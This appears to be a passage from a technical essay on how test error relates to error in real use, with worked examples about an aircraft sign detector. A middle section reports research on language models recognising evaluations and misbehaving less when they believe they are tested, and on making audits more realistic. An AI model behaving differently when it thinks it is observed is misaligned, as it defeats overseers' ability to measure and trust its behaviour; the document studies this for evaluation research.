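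The prediction can still be too rough for a safety requirement. The CIFAR-10 line predicts an error of 6.4% for the best model on the new images, about two percentage points above its actual error.

Some changes of distribution don't produce a clear line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for a data set of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative, so that models with better test results tend to do worse in the new setting. This can happen when the training data contain both wrong labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer. A model can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, and this may barely reduce its accuracy until the features change.

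### Equal test errors, different errors in use

A fitted line describes the typical model, but two models with the same held-out error can behave very differently in use. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' accuracies were almost the same on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Models for detecting eye disease also performed about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

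D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of many equally good models the developers end up with. An invented example with two sign detectors shows how much this can matter:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs missed by day | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Signs missed at night | 4% | 0.2% |
| Error on the test set (5% night) | 0.295% | 0.295% |
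| Error in use (40% night) | 1.66% | 0.26% |

Developers cannot choose between the two networks from the held-out error alone. Separate error figures for day and night would settle the choice, if the time of day was recorded.

Often nobody has recorded the feature that matters. Cima and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters whose rotors rest on a similarly triangular part. A test set with helicopters but no traffic cones would not have revealed the mistake.

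### Predicting the error without labels

Operational inputs are usually plentiful, but labelling them is expensive. Several methods therefore try to predict E_op from unlabelled inputs.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Saurabh Garg, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a simple way to predict a classifier's error on unlabelled operational data, using its confidence in its answers. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 10,000 labelled validation images wrong. The developers find the confidence level that exactly 50 validation images fall below, whether or not these are the images it got wrong. If 1.5% of operational images fall below the same level, the predicted error in use is 1.5%. In the paper's experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

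*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer, which developers can measure without knowing the correct answer. When accuracy in the new setting follows a straight line against held-out accuracy, the agreement rate tends to follow nearly the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a network's accuracy in use from its held-out accuracy.

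Both methods must fail for some changes of distribution. The images of covered signs, for example, are the same whether the airline wants the answer "sign" or "no sign", so a method that uses only images and network outputs makes the same prediction in both cases. The true error differs between the two cases, so the prediction is wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about how the distribution changes, predicting a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new setting.

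The methods can also fail when the correct answers stay the same. If frost on the lens hides the edge of every sign, the network may be highly confident that there is no sign, and the confidence method would count these misses as successes. A second network trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake, so the two would agree. Developers can treat a high label-free prediction of error as a warning, but a low one is weaker evidence because it depends on the assumption that the network's mistakes come with low confidence or disagreement.

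### When a model can tell a test from real use

The domain gap can arise because a language model recognises a test and behaves differently in it than in real use. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, while the best model scored 0.83 overall. Scores reached 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, carrying out a task with tools.

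*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 newer models. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. Writing style may explain some of this. In a separate experiment on real transcripts, the identity of the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

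A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on awareness during a test. The share of cases in which a model spontaneously writes that it is being tested gives a lower limit, because a model can notice without writing it down. Li and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that this share rose from 20% to 80% during training. On some of Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but it was about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested.

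Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer when it believes it is in a test, and gives one 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the test conversations, its measured rate of harmful answers is 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is 0.95%, 95 times as high. This behaviour is hypothetical, but the recognition rates are realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each traditional group of tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations.

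Choosing representative prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the model may detect the test from other clues, such as an implausible search result or a missing system prompt. The test then includes almost no cases that the model classifies as real use, so reweighting the prompts by importance can't recover the error in those cases.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes whether the task or the environment makes a model suspect it is being tested. If real users sometimes make requests that sound like tests, the model will be suspicious of them in real use too, so a test with the same mix of requests still gives a fair estimate. Suspicion caused by the environment, such as by badly simulated tools, occurs only in the test and biases the estimate.

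Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the environment more convincing. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model plays both the user and the environment for the model under test. To measure realism, they showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which seemed more real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%.

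In one of their methods, the auditing model drafts each message several times, a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, and the most realistic version is used. This raised the two figures to 26% and 6%. Another method runs the tested model inside a real coding program instead of an imitation. Ahlqvist and colleagues then made the tasks genuine by starting audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions. Even with the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the audit less than 20% of the time. The remaining difference must come from the environment or the later messages.

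Three of the four models scored higher for concerning behaviour in the more realistic audits than in the ordinary ones, while GPT-5.5 scored lower. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was mostly drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the realistic audits didn't produce. An unrealistic test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error in use.

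Training can widen the domain gap further. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in one test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. The score would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, even if the model had never seen the test questions. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the test, also cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

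### Estimates from real and replayed conversations

Developers can avoid many of these clues by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this in the simulated deployments described earlier, where an unreleased model wrote the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 took these conversations for tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. The 60 predicted rates, for 20 types of misbehaviour in each of three models, were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

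Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which developers can reduce. Changes in the conversations are harder to control. The rate of the typical type of misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although changes to system prompts during the same period make the comparison uncertain. If a new feature attracted new kinds of request, old conversations would not contain them.

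Agents are difficult to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to generate the results of each action, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions labelled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

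Researchers outside the company don't have access to its conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. But for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, so the missing-condition problem described under importance weighting applies here too.

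In all these comparisons, an AI grader measured both the predicted rate and the "real" one. If the grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, it misses it in both measurements, so the forecast still looks accurate. Agreement between the two rates shows that the simulation resembles real use, but only human checks of the grader can show that either rate is correct.

### Monitoring in service

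Once the system is in service, developers can measure E_op directly by labelling a random sample of operational inputs. This is a held-out test on the operational distribution. For the sign detector, an airport map and the aircraft's position show which images should contain a sign, so developers don't have to rely on the network to find them. They also shouldn't rely on pilots' reports, because a pilot distracted enough to need the alert may not notice that it was missing.

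Suppose the developers test the network each month on 500 independent images with signs, and investigate when it misses five or more. If the error is still 0.295%, they can expect about 1.5 misses a month and a false alarm about once every five years. If the error has risen to 1.66%, they can expect about eight misses and have a 92% chance of noticing the rise at the next check.

Monitoring without labels is quicker. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues propose storing the distribution of the training data for each class and comparing it with batches of inputs from the field. One of their measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The system continues if the distance is small and hands over to a person if it is large. In the sign example, suppose every night image is darker than every day image. A rise in the share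 of night images from 5% to 40% would then produce a distance of about 0.35 in brightness, and 40 independent images would usually be enough to detect it.

Such an alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not how much the error has changed. More night flights would hardly affect network B, but network A would miss over five times as many signs. Aslansefat and colleagues also tried to estimate accuracy from the distances, but on one artificial data set two of their measures greatly overestimated the accuracy of a simple classifier.

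A lack of alarms is weaker evidence still. Nobody can compare the full distributions of images with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so monitors compare a few summary measures, such as brightness and contrast. As Cima and colleagues explain, if the summary measures have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but images can change in ways the measures don't capture. Correcting a dark image's brightness before it reaches the network can make this worse, because the brightness reading returns to normal while the detail lost in the dark is still missing.

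The National Academies found little guidance in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating machine-learning systems in operation, and companies are developing their own methods. After incidents with a model designed for long-running tasks, for example, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Because the tests consist of selected failures, they can't give an error rate, so a developer using them still needs the random sample.

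If the sample shows that the error has risen, the developers should first find out which conditions account for the extra misses. If the network still misses 4% of signs at night but there are more night flights, they can update the weight given to night flights and decide whether an overall error of 1.66% is acceptable. If it now misses 8% at night, the old test results no longer describe night operation. The developers have to collect new night images, and the airline may have to stop relying on the detector after dark until they have retrained and retested it.

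## Why the result is an average and what an average leaves open

Suppose the sign detector's developers have avoided every problem described so far. They know the mix of conditions in service, their labels are correct, and they have tested so many images that they know the error in use almost exactly: it is 1%. They still don't know which signs the detector will miss, because networks that behave very differently can have the same error:

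| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Signs missed in snow (1% of images) | 1% | 100% |
| Signs missed in all other conditions | 1% | 0% |
| E_out | 1% | 1% |

E_out is the sum of P(x) × m(f(x), y) over all inputs. Each missed image adds its probability P(x) to the sum, whatever the image shows, so scattered and concentrated misses can give the same total. An airline would count about as many misses over the years with either network, but with network D, crews taxiing in snow would never get an alert.

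The average limits the error in large groups of inputs. A group that makes up a share s of use contributes s × (error in the group) to E_out, so the error in the group is at most E_out/s. With an E_out of 1%, the error is at most 2% in a group that makes up half of all images, and at most 10% in a group that makes up a tenth. In a group that makes up 1% or less, the error could be anything up to 100%.

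For each network, the 1% is the chance that the next image is one in which it misses the sign. A frozen network is deterministic, so whether it misses the sign in a particular image is already fixed. Anyone who knows more about the next image should use a different figure. If it is snowing, the figure for network D is 100%. Network C may also have a blind spot, such as signs half hidden by a parked van, that is equally common in all weathers.

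### Severity, repeated answers and training runs

An error figure also averages over how bad the errors are. Two landing aids could both misjudge an aircraft's position by 1 metre on average, even if one is always wrong by 1 metre and the other is exact in 99% of cases and wrong by 100 metres in the rest.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one. An average error of 3% could mean that the model answers every question wrongly 3% of the time, or that it answers 3% of questions wrongly every time and the rest correctly. Asking a question again helps only in the first case.

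Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistent models are. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and had each of 18 models answer every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

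The five models' average accuracy on a single try was 96.9%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, all sixteen answers would be correct only about 60% of the time. If the models instead got each question either always right or always wrong, with the failed questions spread randomly across families, the figure would be about 88%. The actual figure was close to 88%, so most of these models' errors came from questions they got wrong repeatedly. Small changes to a question mattered a great deal. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which received 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions received 11 between them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use.

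Some estimates also average over training runs, as cross-validation does, although the developers deploy only one model. Models with similar average error can disagree about individual cases. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two standard types of prediction model on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. The models reproducibly disagreed about patients with cardiac diagnoses, so the choice of model could affect which of those patients a hospital treats as high-risk.

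### The two probabilities in a bound

"With 99% confidence, the error is at most 2%" contains two probabilities, and they refer to different random draws. Suppose the network misses 48 signs in a test of 10,000 independent images. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, give the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_out ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

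With δ = 0.01, the allowance is 1.52 percentage points and the limit is 2.0%. The 99% confidence level means that at most one in a hundred random draws of 10,000 test images would give a limit below the true error. The 2.0% limit applies to the probability of an error on a single new image drawn after the test.

Raising the confidence level doesn't make the detector more reliable. With δ set to one in a million, the same test gives a limit of 3.1%, which is a more cautious limit on the same average. With unlimited test images, the developers would know E_out exactly and wouldn't need a confidence level, but the network would still miss the same signs.

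The bound applies to an average, so even a proved bound does not guarantee that the detector finds 98% of signs in every condition. Network D, for example, satisfies the bound but fails whenever it snows.

### Failures that averages hid in medical imaging

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

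In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mainly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

The same researchers tested a network that detects hip fractures. It missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for the 10% figure runs from about 3% to 25%.

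In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to look for groups of X-rays on which a network's accuracy differed, so that a radiologist didn't have to notice the pattern first. They had trained the network to recognise enlarged hearts, and it was right on 87% of 22,281 test X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups that the algorithm found.

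Part of that wider range comes from the method. The algorithm used the network's own predictions to form the groups, so it could put many of the X-rays that the network called positive into one group. In the worst group, the network recognised 98% of the enlarged hearts but also raised a false alarm for 98% of the hearts that were not enlarged. The groups are still useful for deciding where to investigate. In two groups with similar recorded characteristics, the network's recognition rates for enlarged hearts differed by 24 percentage points, and the difference could not be explained from the recorded data.

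### The error in each group

Developers can set a separate requirement for each condition. For the transcription of air traffic control speech, EASA's MLEAP project aimed for a word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speech rate. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls results on subsets an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But according to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 19% of the AI devices the agency has approved come with results by age group.

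Testing a requirement for each group separately takes much more data than testing the overall rate. Suppose the sign detector's developers want to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of signs. If it misses none in the test, 299 independent images are enough for the overall rate. For 50 separate groups, 299 images each would be too few, because there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent limits was wrong. Applying the union bound again, here called the Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to 688 images per group, or 34,400 in total.

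Groups can also combine several attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if a group can require "yes", require "no" or allow either for each attribute. Correcting for this many comparisons raises the requirement only to about 1,400 images per group. But a group that specifies all ten attributes makes up about one image in a thousand on average, so the developers would need about 1.4 million random images to get enough of them. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) provides software that searches such combinations and corrects for the number of comparisons.

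Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the data more efficiently when groups overlap. Their method repeatedly resamples the test data and records the largest discrepancy across all the groups. They tested it on prediction ranges that contained the correct value 90% of the time on average. The input was a number from 0 to 5, and the groups were 1,275 overlapping intervals of that scale. They could certify with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the correct value at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2, but only 80.2% in every interval of length 1.

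Cherian and Candès use a less strict method to flag groups that may have a problem, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The method flagged groups whose false-positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, while keeping the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%.

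All of these methods need somebody to say which groups to check. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a method for which developers choose only the features that can define a group. The method then estimates the error in the worst group of a given size. Developers still have to choose the features because, if any collection of images could count as a group, the worst group for a detector with an error of 1% would be the 1% of images it misses, where its error is 100%.

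### Quantiles and tail means

When the error metric is a number, such as a distance, developers can describe the large errors separately. The 95% quantile, or value at risk, is the error that 95% of cases don't exceed. The conditional value at risk is the mean error in the worst 5% of cases. For the two landing aids, these measures give:

| | Always wrong by 1 m | Exact, but wrong by 100 m in 1% of cases |
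|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1 m | 1 m |
| 95% quantile | 1 m | 0 m |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 m | 20 m |

The quantile makes the more dangerous aid look better, because all of its errors lie beyond the 95% level. The tail mean includes them.

Snell and colleagues bound all such measures at once. They sort the test errors and calculate a curve that, with a chosen confidence, lies on or above the true quantile at every level. Any weighted average of the quantiles then has an upper limit, so developers can report several measures from one test without further correction. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose instructions for a language model.

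Estimating high quantiles takes a lot of data. A test needs at least 2,995 independent cases for its largest error to be a valid 95% confidence limit on the 99.9% quantile. A limit on the tail mean also requires a known maximum error, because the test might have missed a rare case with a very large error. These measures add nothing for a metric that is always 0 or 1, because the mean of the worst 5% is then E_out divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. They also don't identify the inputs on which the large errors occur.

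### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers wide enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the doctor has a trained model and the results of 999 other patients. For each of them, the doctor calculates the distance between the model's prediction and the actual result, then sorts the distances. If the 950th smallest is 6 units, the doctor gives every new patient a range of 6 units on either side of the prediction.

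If the patients are i.i.d., the new patient's distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th, however good or bad the model is. This 95% is an average over both patients and draws of the sample. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older ones.

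Patients would prefer a 95% chance that holds for someone exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution and still give useful ranges. If inputs vary continuously, the ranges must have infinite expected length at almost every input. The sample almost never contains another patient with exactly the same characteristics, so the data can't rule out that this patient responds quite differently from similar ones.

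Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A doctor can get this by demanding 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most 5%. But this makes the ranges much wider, and they proved that no method can do essentially better.

The doctor can still get useful guarantees for a fixed list of groups by calculating a separate range for each. Larger families of groups also allow useful guarantees if their VC dimension is small compared with the sample. Otherwise the doctor must assume something about the distribution, such as that similar patients respond similarly.

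### Formal verification

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, however rare. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace obtains one for networks that approximate a function of a few inputs, each within known limits. Engineers divide the input space into regions and use a solver to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data, divide the region further and try again. They used this method to verify a network-based avionics function.

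The solver uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), and a and b each lie between 0 and 1 in some region. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The solver carries such ranges through the network to get a range for the final output. This range includes every possible output but may be wider than necessary, so the solver can fail to prove something true. Smaller regions usually give tighter ranges.

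*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs to points on a grid before they reach the network. Developers can then run the network on every grid point. With 100 values per input, three inputs give a million combinations and five give ten billion. A 28-by-28-pixel image would give 100 to the power of 784, far too many to check.

Solvers don't have to check every combination, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that they were slow and couldn't handle real aerospace models. Scalability is still one of the two things measured in the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

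Faster solvers alone wouldn't let developers prove that the sign detector is right on every input. A solver also needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a "No Entry" sign. Developers can prove narrower claims, for example that the network will still detect the sign in one particular photograph if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1%, but that proof doesn't cover a photograph taken from another angle.

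Where a proof is possible, it has an advantage over any average because it stays valid when the mix of inputs changes, as long as the inputs remain within the stated set. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) report proofs that these neural networks are safe if the aircraft's movements stay within certain bounds. Relaxing those bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters.

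### When someone chooses the inputs

E_out weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can choose a rare input. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million. An attacker who finds one such prompt can use it repeatedly and share it. Almost every answer the attackers get may then be harmful, while the rate for everyone else remains one in a million. If the developers fix 90% of the harmful prompts, E_out falls by a factor of ten, but attackers can switch to one of the remaining prompts.

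The same applies to small changes in an input. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a thesis written with Airbus, defines an adversarial example as an input that looks normal but fools the algorithm. Suppose one in a thousand small changes to a certain image makes the detector miss the sign. The error on that image is 0.1% if the change is random, as with dirt on the lens, and 100% if a saboteur can choose it. Vidot bounds the error averaged over changes, so the bounds are relevant to dirt but not to sabotage.

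Developers can hire people to attack the system and measure how often they succeed. The result is an average over those attackers, given their skills and the time they had. A more skilled attacker, or one who has read about the earlier attempts, could succeed more often.

### When the average is the right quantity

For many uses, the average is enough. Suppose an email filter sorts a million messages a year for a company and misfiles 1% of them, and each mistake wastes ten seconds of someone's time. If the mistakes are independent, the company can expect 10,000 of them, and the actual number will be within about 200 of that in 95% of years. That adds up to about 28 hours of lost work, and knowing in advance which messages the filter will misfile would hardly affect the decision to use it.

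In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large.

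Christiano also gives a formal version, in which ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that acts as its users would want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most proportional to ρk/√T. With ρ = €1 and k = 1,000, this bound is about 10 cents after 100 million decisions and 1 cent after 10 billion, ignoring constant factors. If one decision can do irreparable damage, ρ is so large that the bound is meaningless.

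The standard proof of such a bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly. Christiano treats catastrophes, which may be too rare to appear in any test, as a separate part of the problem. Even when the stakes of each decision are low, many small decisions can add up to serious harm before anyone corrects it if people can't understand what the system is doing.

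The sign detector is between the email filter and a system that can cause a disaster with one mistake. A single missed alert is usually harmless because the pilots are watching for the sign too. Aviation's safety targets are also average rates. But network D's misses aren't independent. On a snowy day it fails for every aircraft at the airport, and snow also makes it harder for the pilots to see the sign.

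## From error per input to the failure rate of a system

Safety engineers set targets per flight, per flight hour or per mission, while error metrics measure error per input. A taxiing aircraft passes a "No Entry" sign once, and its camera takes twelve pictures on the way. The crew needs the alert, however many of the twelve pictures the network gets right. To calculate the rate of missing alerts from the miss rate per picture, the developers also need to know how the misses are spread over encounters with signs, which they can't work out from the miss rate.

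### A target for one sign

Aviation engineers list the ways a function can fail, grade each failure by its worst credible effect and look up the probability that regulators allow for it. Pai calls this limit a quantitative safety objective and defines it as an upper limit on the average probability of the adverse event per flight, usually divided by the exposure. The limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour for a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic one.

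The sign detector is part of an emergency braking system. Pai considers only the system's alert, not its automatic braking. Failure of the alert counts as minor because the pilots are looking for the signs too. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to its possible causes, then divides the allowance among those causes. The network and its confirmation software get 4×10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, a tenth of what 10⁻³ per hour would allow over the assumed four-hour flight. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, and Pai treats each taxi operation as one encounter with a sign, so the allowance per taxi operation is half that figure, 2×10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

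The target does not require proof that the alert will work at a particular sign on a particular morning. It is an average, so an average error is the right kind of figure to compare with it. However, the target is averaged over signs, while the network's miss rate is averaged over images.

### Six detections out of twelve

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) analysed an earlier version of the system, and Pai keeps its operating figures. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², and the network has to work from up to 85 metres away. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the twelve images, so the camera takes roughly ten a second.

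The software confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images show a detection, in any order. Engineers call this a K-of-N rule. The system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven images or more. Let p be the miss rate per image. If the misses are independent, any particular pattern with i misses has probability p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), and there are C(12, i) such patterns, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. So

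P(sign missed) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

At p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms bring the total to 5.0×10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the target rate. The total rises steeply with p and reaches the target of 2×10⁻⁴ at about p = 0.124. Pai takes 0.124 as the highest tolerable miss rate and specifies 0.1 to leave a margin.

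The threshold of six is a compromise. A threshold of five would raise the highest tolerable miss rate to about 0.17, and a threshold of seven would lower it to about 0.083. But a lower threshold makes false alarms more likely. If some other object made the network report a sign in 10% of images, independently, twelve images would produce a false alarm 0.05% of the time with a threshold of six and 0.43% with a threshold of five. Pai assumes that no such objects are in view and leaves false alarms for later work, acknowledging that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

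Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a threshold of five and a miss rate of at most 0.19. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, though they accepted that a binomial distribution is more precise. Their figures give 4.0×10⁻⁴ missed signs under the binomial formula, twice the target.

### The allowance for a misleading test

Pai uses the margin between 0.1 and 0.124 to set a test requirement. A safety factor of one half reduces this margin of 0.024 to a tolerance of 0.012. With δ = 0.001, this tolerance requires the 26,393 independent samples mentioned earlier, a figure that is valid only for a test set.

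Suppose the network misses the sign in exactly 10% of the test images, and the true rate is higher by the full tolerance of 0.012. At p = 0.112, the formula gives 1.05×10⁻⁴ missed signs, still about half the target. The developers have to add the tolerance before they convert, because it is a rate per image and the converted figure is a rate per sign. If they converted first and then added 0.012 to the 5.0×10⁻⁵, the result would be sixty times the target.

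Pai chose δ in proportion to the safety target, but δ can't be added to the missed-sign rate, because it is the probability that the test as a whole misleads the developers. If that happens, every aircraft that carries the detector is affected on every flight.

### When the images fail together

All of this assumes that the twelve misses are independent, but the images are only a tenth of a second apart. EASA's *CoDANN II* describes two ways an error on one frame could relate to an error on the next. If the error comes from an isolated weak point in the network, where changing a single pixel could correct the output, the next frame has no more than the usual chance of an error. A run of errors is likely, however, if the aircraft is somewhere that the training data covered poorly or where the task is harder. *CoDANN II* presents these as arguments and doesn't measure how often each case occurs.

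In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. The confirmation rule then has no effect, and the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Each encounter has its own miss rate, high for a sign in glare and low for one in good light, and the misses within an encounter are independent given that rate. The rates follow a beta distribution with mean p, and ρ is the resulting correlation between two images of the same sign. With a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability of i misses is

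C(12, i) × B(i + a, 12 − i + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. Adding up the terms from seven to twelve gives 0.0081, or one missed sign in 123. The same calculation for other correlations, always with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, gives:

| Correlation ρ | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.25 times |
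| 0.01 | 0.018% | 0.9 times |
| 0.02 | 0.044% | 2.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 363 times |
| 1 | 10% | 500 times |

A correlation only slightly above 0.01 uses up Pai's whole safety margin. If ρ is 0.1, which would be modest for pictures taken so close together, the network can miss the sign in at most about 0.9% of images and still meet the target, instead of 12.4%.

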